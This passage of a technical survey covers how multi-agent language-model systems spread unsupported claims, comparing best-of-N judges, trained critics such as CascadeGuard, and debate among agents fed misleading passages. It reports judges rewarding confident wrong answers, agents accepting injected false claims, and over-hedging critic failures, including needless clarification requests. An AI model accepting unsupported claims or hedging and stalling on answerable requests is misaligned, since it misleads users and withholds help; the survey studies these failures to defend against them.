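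Yano and colleagues explain when the turn comes. Let right answers have a mean score $\mu_c$ with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers a lower mean $\mu_w$ with a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. In a small sample, the higher mean usually wins. In a large one, the more variable group produces the most extreme scores, so a wrong answer tends to win. If the scores follow normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly $n^*$ candidates, where

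$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With means of 7 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.7, $n^*$ is about 59, but it rises to about 3,000 if the larger standard deviation is 1.5. The formula is too sensitive and too approximate for choosing between four candidates and eight, but it shows why a judge that is right on average can still be dangerous at large N. Across six reward models and thousands of sets of mathematics and programming answers, wrong answers often had more variable scores than right ones.

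The 2025 paper by Huang, Block and colleagues addresses the problem with a selection rule that limits how strongly the system can favor high-scoring but improbable replies, so that a larger N does no harm beyond a certain point. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer a simpler variant that provably removes the problem when success means winning pairwise comparisons. For a dialogue system that draws eight candidates, a judge that doesn't reward confident detail is probably more important than either method. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that reward models are known to favor certain formatting and surface patterns, which a false reply can easily have.

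### Recent results on factual questions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. On factual questions, the recent results are worse. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them, including votes weighted by confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single sample. The models' confidence didn't help because it was about as good at predicting other models' answers as at predicting the correct ones.

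A scorer that works well in one field may fail in another. Weaver scores candidates by combining many judges and reward models. Iyengar reports that picking the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on mathematics but about 43% on the science questions, where using a single judge to accept or reject candidates was more accurate.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a theoretical reason for expecting little from extra computing alone. For a prompt $c$ with correct answer $A$, they prove that

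$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

where $\hat p$ is the trained model, $\hat R$ is the system's final answer, and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However many samples the system draws, its answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model already has. Their main experiments lengthened the model's reasoning instead of drawing more samples, but the proof covers both.

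Search changes the effect of extra computing because it brings in new information. When GPT-5 mini could search, extra computing raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, its accuracy stayed the same and it gave more wrong answers.

Giving the warranty text to the judge would also bring in new information, but only the judge could use it. The judge could reject every candidate that claims coverage, but it couldn't add the exclusion if no candidate mentioned it. The text is more useful to the service agent, and ideally both should have it.

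### The rubric in the CascadeGuard study

Cao and colleagues used best-of-N as another baseline for CascadeGuard. The system generates eight candidates, and GPT-4-turbo scores them on a rubric with three criteria in one more call, for a total of nine calls per turn.

| Criterion | What the judge should reward |
|---|---|
| Task progress | Movement toward the stated goal |
| Norm compliance | None of the five classes of norm violation |
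| Factual support | No endorsement of unsupported claims; calibrated uncertainty or a request for verification when the evidence is insufficient |

The judge gives each candidate one score from 0 to 10 and a one-sentence reason. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the reply, and a fixed rule breaks ties. On Persuasion-Conflict, this method cut the unsupported-claim rate only from 14.0% to 11.2%.

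One likely weakness is that the single score lets progress compensate for missing support. Suppose a judge privately gives the candidate that promises a refund 9 for progress, 10 for norms and 4 for support, and gives the candidate that asks for the warranty 4, 10 and 9. Both average 7.7, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether the shop makes a false promise. A builder can avoid this by making support a condition and ranking only the candidates that meet it. For the shop, the instruction could be:

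> For each candidate, list every factual claim, including anything it takes for granted. For each claim, quote the document that supports it, or write "none". Messages from other agents are not documents. Reject the candidate if any claim is marked "none". Score each remaining candidate from 0 to 10 for progress toward resolving the complaint. If no candidates remain, write "reject all".

### Ties, diversity and the number of candidates

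Ties are more common than one would expect on a scale from 0 to 10. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of all pairs tied. It picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice, and achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Yet its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, which many teams would accept. Much of that correlation came from differences in reply quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between replies to the same prompt.

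A fixed tie-breaking rule makes the choice repeatable but no better. Comparing replies directly can improve it. When Landesberg asked the judge which of two replies was better, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. The advantage was less reliable with four candidates and a limited budget. Comparing only the candidates tied for first place keeps the number of extra calls small.

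Variety grows more slowly than the number of candidates. On one set of competition problems, Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions by meaning and found about 1.2 groups among two samples and 2.5 among 32. Changing the context should add more variety. For turn 3, a system could remove the service agent's warranty claim from the context for half the candidates, or add an instruction for some candidates to name the document that would settle the case. Either change could produce a clean candidate when sampling from the full context can't.

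Generating candidates one at a time and stopping at the first that passes also saves money. In the original example, without contamination, this takes 1.4 candidates on average instead of eight and gives the same 87.5%. However, the wait is longer when the first candidate fails, whereas eight parallel calls take little longer than one.

Finally, the system needs a rule for rejecting every candidate. Cao and colleagues don't describe one for their baseline. Without such a rule, the system sends the least bad candidate even when all eight are bad. With a perfect judge and $q = 0.2$, the rule would replace a false claim on one turn in five with a request for the missing document or a transfer to a person.

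Repeated rejection suggests that the context is contaminated. With the same imperfect judge, $q = 0.2$ and independent errors, a first candidate that passes has a 79% chance of being clean. After three rejections, the probability that the context is contaminated rises from 20% to 80%, and a fourth candidate that passes is clean only a third of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for mathematics problems, where the more attempts it takes to get a first pass, the more likely that pass is to be false. In the service example, the agent should stop after three rejections and ask for the warranty.

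## Scoring replies with separate critics

A builder can give each criterion its own critic instead of asking one judge for a single score. The speaker then only proposes replies, and a fixed rule selects one using the critics' scores. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes generating candidates and recognizing the best one as distinct problems. Separating them lets the builder replace a bad critic without changing the speaker.

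### Critics that comment and critics that vote

Early systems used critics to guide rewriting. *N-Critics* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) sent the main model's answer to several other open models and back to the main model itself, collected the comments in one prompt, and had the main model rewrite its answer up to four times. In one example, the question was what the fashion model Eva Herzigová advertised with the slogan "hello boys". The main model answered with her name. One critic objected that the answer should be a product, another suggested Wonderbra, and the main model adopted that answer.

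The second critic was right, but it supplied the name from memory, without a source. A critic that writes comments can therefore introduce an unsupported claim of its own. Having critics return only a score avoids this because it adds no text to the conversation.

With critics, Llama-70B's share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.2% to 78.0% on 400 trivia questions, and by about two points and one point on two other question sets. Comments from models with 13 billion parameters didn't help on these factual tasks, and sometimes made the answers worse. Such small critics were good enough for reducing toxic language, where average toxicity fell from 0.213 to 0.068 and the benefit leveled off after four critics. (The loop stopped once measured toxicity fell below 10%, so the low final score is partly built in.)

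Critics can also vote on candidates. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, used ordinary language models as verifiers, each with a prompt to check one aspect of an answer and approve or reject it. With $m$ verifiers, a candidate $o$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v=1}^{m} b_v(o)$$

where $b_v(o)$ is 1 if verifier $v$ approves and 0 if it does not. The candidate with the most approvals wins. They chose yes-or-no verdicts because separately trained reward models use different scales, so adding up their scores makes little sense.

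In one example, five verifiers checked a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and three rejected it. Of the other two, one had to answer without reasoning first, and the other was checking unit conversions in a problem that had no units. With 16 candidates per problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 66.0% accuracy on competition mathematics when verifiers voted on the answer, compared with 61.7% when a reward model chose it and 59.0% when the most common answer was used. For GPT-4o, the reward model did better than the verifiers, with 80.7% accuracy compared with 76.3%.

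Counting approvals would be a poor way for the shop to judge replies. If nine verifiers check qualities such as tone and grammar and only one checks factual support, a reply that invents warranty cover would still get nine of the ten approvals.

### How CascadeGuard selects a reply

CascadeGuard uses three critics, one each for usefulness, norms and factual support. At each turn, GPT-4o-mini writes eight candidates and every critic scores each of them. The scores for norms and support each have a weight of 0.5. The system sometimes revises the reply, which adds 0.7 calls per turn on average.

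Cao and colleagues give the weights in their supplement, but neither the supplement nor the abstract contains the exact scoring rule. The simplest rule that fits the description is

$$S = u + 0.5\,n + 0.5\,e$$

where $u$, $n$ and $e$ are the scores for usefulness, norms and factual support, from 0 to 1. The real rule may subtract penalties instead, but the ranking would be the same if each penalty is 1 minus the score. Cao and colleagues also varied each weight from 0 to 1 while holding the other at 0.5. Results were stable between 0.25 and 0.75, and extreme weights lowered the success rate.

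According to the supplement, the system stops revising early once the norm critic's score exceeds a threshold, which cuts the average number of calls from 2.0 to 0.7. Taken literally, this rule is strange, because a polite reply with an invented fact violates no norm and so can skip revision.

### How Cao and colleagues trained the critics

Each critic is a small network trained on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3-8B. Cao and colleagues got most of the labels from GPT-4o, using 180,000 queries with five worked examples in each prompt. People then labeled 2,400 items for norms and 1,800 for factual support, to check and correct GPT-4o's labels. The team used another 600 items to measure how well people and the model agreed.

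None of these human labels seem to concern usefulness. The supplement gives no accuracy figures for the individual critics, so readers cannot tell how often the factual critic is right, or whether the improvement comes from one good critic or three mediocre ones.

The critics work with models other than the one whose dialogues they were trained on. Cao and colleagues trained them with GPT-4o-mini and reused them unchanged with GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3 Haiku. Actionable accuracy was 14 to 18 points higher than with the usefulness critic alone, and propagation was roughly three quarters lower. A builder could therefore upgrade the speaker without immediately retraining the critics, although all four models date from about the same period.

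Cao and colleagues recommend keeping separate version numbers for the critics and the speaker, so that a builder can go back to an older critic. They also advise testing each new critic on a fixed set of hard cases, including indirect endorsements and failed searches, before using it with customers.

### Three candidates scored by hand

Suppose the claims agent is about to write turn 3. It has read that the warranty covers water damage, but neither agent has the warranty text. The scores below are invented, and the total follows the rule above.

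| Candidate | Usefulness | Norms | Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agreed, the warranty covers water damage, so approve the refund. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| B. Nothing in the file shows what the warranty says about liquids. Please send the terms. | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.55 |
| C. Tell the customer that the warranty expired last month, and close the case. | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

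With the usefulness critic alone, A would rank first and the false claim would spread. C would rank second, although it tells the agent to lie. Adding the other two critics puts B first and C far behind.

But B wins by only 0.05. If the usefulness critic had given A the full 1.0, A would have won with 1.60. A would also win if the weight on support were 0.25, which is within the range Cao and colleagues found stable. With the scores in the table, B wins only if the weight is above $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. At a weight of 0.5, no difference in support can make up for a lead of more than 0.5 in usefulness when the norm scores are equal.

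The shop can rule out this trade by making support a condition here too, with a minimum score that every reply must reach.

### Minimum scores in AMEND

Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, uses such minimum scores for rewriting abusive messages in civil language. Three versions of the same model, with different instructions, each write a candidate. One makes the smallest possible edit, another changes the tone, and another paraphrases the whole message. Separate critics then score toxicity $T$, preservation of meaning $M$ and fluency $F$, each from 0 to 1. A candidate is eligible only if $M$ is at least 0.72 and $F$ at least 0.70. Among the eligible ones, the system picks the highest value of

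$$U = 0.55(1-T) + 0.30M + 0.15F$$

With a weighted sum alone, an evasive reply could outscore a faithful one. A perfectly fluent and polite sentence on a different subject might have $T = 0$, $F = 1$ and $M = 0.1$, for a total of 0.73. A fluent and faithful rewrite with $M = F = 0.95$ that is still fairly rude ($T = 0.5$) gets 0.70. The minimum for meaning disqualifies the off-topic sentence regardless of its total.

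In the warranty example, a minimum support score of 0.7 would disqualify A and C, so B would win however useful A seemed. If every candidate accepted the false claim, none would be eligible. AMEND then rejects them all and marks the one that came closest to qualifying as a target for repair.

Each of AMEND's critics works in isolation and assesses one criterion. It receives the original message and the candidate, but not which version of the model wrote the candidate. This should keep a role description from influencing the score. In the shop, a critic doesn't need to be told that a reply comes from "the warranty specialist", because the job title isn't evidence about the warranty.

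Wang tested the system on 100 abusive sentences, using a joint score that multiplies the absence of listed abusive words, overlap with a human rewrite, and fluency. Choosing among the three versions gave 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single version. Allowing up to three rounds raised this only to 0.595, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In some runs, the text alternated between polite and abusive.

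A shorter procedure scored 0.660 on another 100 sentences, against 0.611 for the version with up to three rounds. It allows at most one repair, which must be the smallest possible edit of the words the toxicity critic marked, and accepts the repair only if it makes the text less toxic or leaves fewer marked words.

These results favor varied candidates and short repairs, but they provide little evidence about minimum scores or isolated critics, because Wang didn't compare minimum scores with a plain weighted sum, or isolated critics with informed ones. A single model with four billion parameters also wrote and criticized all the replies. The argument for a minimum therefore rests on the arithmetic, which is fairly convincing on its own, and a builder still has to find a threshold that doesn't reject too many good replies.

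### Results on contradictory claims

Persuasion-Conflict is the main test of whether CascadeGuard limits the spread of claims. Its 200 test dialogues cover negotiation, calming an upset person, checking facts against conflicting sources, and persuading someone without manipulation. Each dialogue gives the agents private information and contains at least two claims that can't both be true. Cao and colleagues compared seven methods. The previous sections introduced all of them except the version with only the usefulness critic.

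| Method | Goal reached | Actionable accuracy | Norm violations | Unsupported claims | Propagation | Calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 62.8% | 48.2% | 21.2% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | 69.8% | 58.6% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | 68.8% | 57.1% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 8.5% | 9.0 |
| Verification prompting | 70.8% | 60.8% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 6.1% | 9.0 |
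| Rule-based filter | 55.4% | 52.0% | 6.4% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 11.4 |
| Usefulness critic only | 68.2% | 56.1% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 8.6 |
| CascadeGuard | 80.6% | 76.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 8.6 |

Verification prompting is the strongest baseline on every measure except norm violations. CascadeGuard's actionable accuracy is 15.6 points higher, and its propagation rate is 62% lower (2.3% against 6.1%). The standard errors are far too small for chance to explain either difference.

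CascadeGuard's advantage over verification prompting, the strongest baseline, is smaller in the human labels from the study of endorsement types than in the detector's results. Annotators found endorsement in 10.7% of cases with verification prompting and 5.5% with CascadeGuard, a reduction of 49%. Explicit agreement fell by 59%, but hedged agreement fell by only a third.

The version with only the usefulness critic also generates eight candidates and occasionally revises, so it uses about as much computing as CascadeGuard. Its propagation rate is 10.4%, hardly below the single model's 10.9%, so nearly all of CascadeGuard's reduction comes from the critics for norms and support. Choosing the most useful of eight replies evidently barely limits the spread of false claims, since a reply that accepts a colleague's claim and moves on usually looks useful.

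The best-of-N judge's rubric covers norms and factual support, but best-of-N's actionable accuracy is only one point higher than with the usefulness critic alone. The single score may have let progress outweigh the other criteria, or the untrained judge may have been poor at spotting unsupported claims. The experiment can't separate these explanations because CascadeGuard changed both the scoring and the training. Testing a version with one trained critic and a combined score would have helped separate them.

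CascadeGuard also reaches the goal more often than the usefulness-only version, by 12.4 points, which is surprising because constraints usually reduce success somewhat. But when three people rated 100 of the dialogues from 1 to 5, they saw little difference in progress toward the goal (4.24 for CascadeGuard and 4.11 for usefulness alone, p = 0.18). They saw large differences in factual support (4.02 against 3.14) and social plausibility (4.18 against 3.21). The evidence therefore seems stronger for the improvements in factual support and social plausibility than for the improvement in reaching the goal.

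The headline figures in the abstract also need to be read with their baselines in mind. Cao and colleagues report that CascadeGuard improves success by 12 to 13 points, which is the gain over the usefulness-only version. The gain over verification prompting is smaller, at 9.8 points on Persuasion-Conflict and 8.0 on Overcooked-AI. They also report 69% to 77% fewer norm violations, a range that seems to mix two comparisons. On these two benchmarks, the reduction is 69% and 71% against the usefulness-only version, and 76% and 77% against the single model.

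### Cooking, search and two external tests

CascadeGuard also came first on every other test. The next table compares it with the strongest baseline on each one. That baseline is verification prompting for Overcooked-AI and MultiWOZ-Conflict, and for the search tests it is a system in which the model reranks the retrieved passages before answering.

| Test | Measure | Strongest baseline | Usefulness critic only | CascadeGuard |
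|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | Actionable accuracy | 71.6% | 65.4% | 84.2% |
| TopiOCQA (search) | Unsupported claims | 9.2% | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| QReCC (search) | Unsupported claims | 10.0% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| TREC CAsT 2020 (search) | Unsupported claims | 9.6% | not tested | 5.2% |
| MultiWOZ-Conflict (external) | Actionable accuracy | 54.8% | 51.7% | 70.9% |
| DSTC11-InfoSeek (external) | Unsupported claims | 12.4% | 14.2% | 6.1% |

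Cao and colleagues ran 1,500 episodes of Overcooked-AI in three kitchens. CascadeGuard served 4.79 dishes per episode, compared with 4.06 for verification prompting and 3.71 with the usefulness critic alone. The other two critics may help here because keeping to an agreed division of work is a norm that also gets more dishes served. The rule-based filter, which rejects bad replies but does not favor good ones, had nearly as few norm violations as CascadeGuard (5.6% against 4.3%) but served only 2.96 dishes per episode.

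In the search tests, an agent finds passages and answers from them over several turns. On TopiOCQA, a relevant passage was among the first ten in 71.2% of turns with CascadeGuard and 67.4% with reranking. Answer quality rose from 56.6 to 60.1 out of 100. People who checked the citations found that 89.4% supported the answer, compared with 71.8% when replies were scored on usefulness alone.

With a factual critic, requests for clarification fell from 18.4% of turns to 12.6%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the system answering directly when the retrieved evidence is good enough. The agents in the warranty dialogue have no retrieved evidence, so a question is often their best reply.

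These comparisons with reranking are less fair than those in dialogue because CascadeGuard used five calls per turn and the reranker used four. Cao and colleagues also did not test verification prompting, the strongest baseline elsewhere, on the search tasks.

The two external tests matter more, because Cao and colleagues did not use them to train the critics or adjust the settings. MultiWOZ-Conflict has 520 task-oriented dialogues with conflicting claims, and DSTC11-InfoSeek has 312 dialogues in which documents contradict each other. On MultiWOZ-Conflict, propagation was 3.6% with CascadeGuard, 7.8% with verification prompting and 12.4% with usefulness alone. The critics' training apparently generalizes beyond one benchmark, though a test designed and run by another group would still be useful.

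### Blocking the claim or blocking the agreement

A system can try to stop an unsupported claim when an agent first makes it or when another agent accepts it. Cao and colleagues tested both approaches on Persuasion-Conflict by blocking injections in one set of runs and endorsements in another.

| Condition | Propagation by detector | Propagation by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10.9% | 10.8% |
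| Injection blocked | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Endorsement blocked | 4.7% | 4.6% |

Blocking endorsement cut propagation by 57%, about 2.2 times as much as blocking injection, which cut it by 26%. The ratio was similar in dialogues of exactly 12 turns and in messages of 25 to 35 tokens, so differences in length do not explain it.

Cao and colleagues conclude that suppressing endorsement matters more than blocking injection. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A perfect block on injection would leave nothing to spread, and propagation would fall to zero. It fell by only a quarter, so most unsupported claims must have got past the block. Some may have come from the scenarios themselves, which include contradictory claims as part of the setup. Suppose that a claim spreads only if one agent makes it and another accepts it, so that propagation is proportional to the product of the two rates:

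$$P \propto I \times E$$

In this simple model, halving either $I$ or $E$ halves $P$, so neither step matters more. A ratio of 2.2 therefore only means that the block on endorsement worked better than the block on injection. The supplement doesn't state what share of injections or endorsements each block was designed to stop.

The result is also partly true by definition, because endorsements count toward propagation. In the human labels, endorsement fell from 6.5% to 1.8%, which accounts for 4.7 of the 6.2 percentage points by which propagation fell. If the rest is repetition, then repetition fell from 4.3% to 2.8%. This smaller effect is more interesting because it suggests that speakers repeat a claim less often when nobody has agreed with it.

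The human labels can't confirm the ratio, however. They cover 160 turns per condition, so the three rates correspond to about 17, 13 and 7 turns. The difference between 17 and 13 could easily be chance. The published standard errors are less than half of what 160 turns would give, and close to what one would get by treating six people's labels for the same turn as six independent observations.

Builders still have good reasons to check what an agent accepts as well as what it asserts. An unsupported claim can come from a customer, a web page or another company's agent, and the shop can use a critic only on its own claims agent. That critic should treat "let's move on to the amount" as accepting the warranty claim, because penalizing only explicit agreement will mostly teach the system to accept claims silently.

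Blocking turn 3 alone isn't enough either, because the service agent's statement would remain in both contexts and turn 4 could still promise the refund. CascadeGuard scores every turn, so it can act at either point, and it reduced both injection and endorsement in all four dialogue categories.

Blocking agreement can also prevent useful corrections. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a revision made under the influence of other agents is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that stops only harmful revisions would therefore have to determine whether the original answer was right. A critic for factual support has the easier task of checking whether any document backs the claim. But it would also reject a true claim made from memory, such as a colleague's correct statement that the warranty excludes liquids. Asking for the document is a sensible response to an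 unsupported claim, whether it is true or false.

### When CascadeGuard fails

Cao and colleagues sorted CascadeGuard's failures into four groups, averaged here over Overcooked-AI, Persuasion-Conflict and TopiOCQA.

| Failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent hedges although a confident answer was right | 7.4% |
| The system wrongly flags a valid claim as unsupported | 5.1% |
| The reply scores well on norms and support but makes too little progress | 4.2% |
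| The system misses an indirect endorsement | 3.8% |
| At least one of these | 15.5% |

Three of the four are forms of excessive caution. False flags happen mainly when the evidence supports a claim in different words or when the search missed some of the evidence. In one example of too little progress, the agent asked for clarification twice in a row when the user expected an answer.

The percentages are hard to interpret because of how Cao and colleagues chose the episodes. For each benchmark, they examined 200 episodes in which CascadeGuard had failed the task or behaved unexpectedly, sampled separately by outcome. If the 15.5% is a share of those episodes, about 85% of them showed none of the four failures, which would be odd for episodes chosen for their problems. If it is a share of all episodes, Cao and colleagues must have corrected for the selection, but the supplement doesn't explain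 how.

In either case, 15.5% isn't an overall failure rate. On Persuasion-Conflict, 16.8% of dialogues have at least one of the four failures, yet CascadeGuard misses the goal in 19.4% and fails the stricter test of actionable accuracy in 23.6%. Some failures must therefore fall outside the four groups. The table is more useful as a ranking, and over-hedging comes first on every benchmark.

Lowering the weight on factual support should reduce the over-hedging but would let more unsupported claims through. Cao and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights to the risks of each application, and passing a case to a person if support is still doubtful after revision. An accurate critic can still do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes one that made results much worse by interrupting runs that would have succeeded.

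### How far to trust the figures

The only source on CascadeGuard is a preprint by researchers at one company, and several of the preprint's numbers don't match. In one table, Cao and colleagues report propagation on Persuasion-Conflict as 10.9% for a single model and 2.3% for CascadeGuard. In another table, with the same detector, they report 11.3% and 2.1%. They give CascadeGuard's calls per turn as 8.6 in the results and 8.7 in the breakdown of calls. For MultiWOZ-Conflict, they put the gain over verification prompting at 16.8 points in the text, but the table implies 16.1.

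Most of these differences are too small to matter, but one on TopiOCQA is more serious. Cao and colleagues report that CascadeGuard finds a relevant passage 9.2 points more often than a single model (confidence interval 7.4 to 11.0). The main table gives 71.2% for CascadeGuard and 64.2% for the single model, a difference of 7.0 points, which lies outside that interval. The two figures must come from different runs or different versions of the data. This doesn't change the ranking of the methods on any benchmark, but the decimals aren't reliable.

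The comparison also gives CascadeGuard an advantage that the number of calls doesn't capture. Its critics were trained on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini that wrote the replies, while verification prompting used no training. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4o's judgment, and a trained version of verification prompting might close some of the gap.

All the models are old by now. A current model may write fewer unsupported claims, leaving less for the critics to remove, but it may also phrase the remaining ones more convincingly than the examples the critics learned from. Builders can test the idea with little work before training their own critics. They can have a current model score each criterion in a separate call, set a minimum score for support, and compare the result with selecting replies for usefulness alone.

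## Having agents discuss and vote

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and can then change their own, whereas critics score a reply without joining the conversation. The debate usually has four steps.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The system shows every agent the others' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer. The second and third steps can repeat for several rounds.
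4. A fixed rule turns the agents' last answers into a single one.

According to *The Confident Liar* (2026), Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 to make models' answers more factual and consistent, on the theory that agents would catch each other's mistakes. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) cites an early, broad comparison by Smit and colleagues in which debate needed careful configuration to reliably beat simpler methods.

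The rule in the last step is usually *voting* or *consensus*. Voting gives every agent the same weight. Under consensus, the agents are supposed to agree on one answer through discussion, but the program still has to select a message to take that answer from. Becker and colleagues use the answer from the last agent to speak in the final round, which gives that agent far more influence than a single vote would.

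In the warranty dialogue, any agent that joined a debate after turn 3 and read the history would start out misinformed.

### Debate compared with a silent vote

When a group answers correctly despite one misinformed agent, the others may have persuaded it to change its answer, or they may just have outnumbered it. To separate these explanations, Becker and colleagues ran a control for every debate in which some of the three agents read a false passage. They drew three independent answers from the same model, showing it the passage for as many answers as there were agents that had read it in the debate, and took the majority answer without any discussion.

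Their questions come from three existing tests. The model has to fill a blank using common sense in the first, judge whether most people would find an action ethical in the second, and give facts that take several steps to find in the third. For each of 1,142 questions, Llama 3.3 wrote a misleading statement and then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumor, satire and propaganda, for a total of 10,278 passages. The style made little difference. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by at most 6.

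Many of the passages are hardly false. One question asks which neighbor of Vietnam has the calling code 855 (it is Cambodia), and the supposed false fact is only that travelers confuse the codes. For the debates, Becker and colleagues therefore kept 395 questions whose passages two models had judged to point to a wrong answer. On the common-sense and ethics tests, these passages did three to seven times as much damage as the rest, so the debates show the effect of strongly misleading text.

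The three models were Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and all agents in a debate used the same model. GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on the ethics questions shows the typical pattern.

| Agents given the false passage | Silent vote | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| One of three | 85.1% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Two of three | 38.6% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
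| All three | 20.2% | 44.2% | 48.2% |

When one agent was misinformed, debate was not significantly better than the silent vote for any model or test. On the ethics questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, even when the debate ended in a vote. When a majority was misinformed, debate recovered up to 24 points when agents decided by vote and up to 29 when they decided by consensus. Llama 3.3 was a partial exception, because its debates scored below the silent vote on the common-sense questions at every level of exposure.

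The recovery was also far from complete. When all three agents had read the passage, the debate still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen it.

Part of the recovery may come from the passage's position in the prompt rather than from discussion. In the debates, the passage was in the description of the agent's role, while in the silent votes it came directly after the question. If a model relies more on text next to the question, the passage would do more harm in the silent votes even if discussion had no effect. Repeating the silent votes with the passage in the role description would show how much of the recovery is due to position.

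### Dilution, dissent and the last word

Simple counting explains most of the resistance to one misinformed agent. On the ethics questions, GLM-4.7 was right 87.3% of the time without the passage and 23.0% of the time with it. If two uninformed agents and one misinformed agent answer independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.873^2 + 2(0.873)(0.127)(0.230) = 0.813$$

With two misinformed agents, the same calculation gives 36.2%. The measured rates for the silent vote, 85.1% and 38.6%, were close to the calculated ones. Becker and colleagues call this effect *dilution*. It doesn't require any agent to notice that the passage is false.

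Their debates among five agents also suggest that majorities win by outvoting misinformed agents, since only 10% to 36% of those that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

Discussion adds a risk that a silent vote doesn't have, since the misinformed agent can win over its peers. It isn't unusually persuasive, though. When an uninformed agent disagreed with it in the first round, the uninformed agent adopted its answer in the next round 10% to 32% of the time. When two uninformed agents disagreed, one adopted the other's answer 26% to 71% of the time. (Part of this gap arises because an uninformed agent that dissents usually has the right answer.)

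The misinformed agent has more influence because it disagrees more often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, while uninformed agents disagreed with each other in 7% to 39%. For example, if a misinformed agent disagrees with its peer in 80% of debates and persuades it in 20% of those, it changes the peer's answer in 16% of all debates. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 10% of debates and persuades its peer in half of those changes the peer's answer in 5%.

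Speaking order matters even more. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the outcome, which is the main reason consensus did worse than voting on the ethics questions when one agent was misinformed.

Becker and colleagues recommend voting when misinformed agents are likely to be a minority and consensus when they are likely to be a majority. This is hard to apply because a builder rarely knows how many agents a false claim has reached, but the agents' sources are a reasonable guide. Three agents that searched separately probably didn't rely on the same bad page, so a vote is safer. If all three read the same summary, an error in it may have reached all of them, and neither rule is likely to fix it.

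### A warning before the debate and a verifier after it

Becker and colleagues tested two simple remedies. The first was a sentence in every agent's instructions warning that any extra information might be wrong and telling the agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. The next table shows accuracy without and with the warning, for debates that ended in a vote and in which all three agents had read the false passage.

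| Test | Llama 3.3 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 50.3% to 58.5% | 45.4% to 61.7% | 47.5% to 65.0% |
| Ethics | 43.0% to 53.5% | 48.2% to 64.0% | 42.1% to 56.1% |
| Facts | 37.8% to 41.8% | 24.5% to 35.7% | 28.6% to 44.9% |

The largest gain from the warning was 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. With one misinformed agent, the warning helped in fewer cases because the majority was usually right already. When the passage was true or absent, the warning didn't significantly hurt performance under voting. Under consensus, however, it lowered GLM-4.7's score on the common-sense questions by about 7 points when there was no passage.

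These tests favor the warning because the models can often answer correctly without the passage and only have to choose their own answer over the passage's. In the shop, the warning could at best lead the claims agent to treat the sentence about water damage as uncertain and request the text.

The second remedy was a verifier agent. After the discussion, it listed every factual claim that the question didn't support and labeled each one plausible or doubtful. The other agents received this report when they gave their final answers and voted. The report changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy significantly, and it lowered accuracy on the ethics questions by 7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8 for GLM-4.7.

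Becker and colleagues blame the timing, because the report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. Their prompts make this explanation more convincing. At the final stage, each agent is told to extract the solution from its previous response, with the instruction "Do not modify the text." The agent therefore receives the verifier's objections when it is no longer allowed to change its answer, so they can affect only the vote. The warning, by contrast, was in the instructions from the first message.

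However, the experiment doesn't prove that timing was the cause. Becker and colleagues tested the verifier only with one misinformed agent, which left less room for improvement. The verifier also had no documents, and it had to list true background facts along with false ones. Giving the agents the same report after the first round would be a better test of timing.

### Whether a filter can block harmful changes of mind

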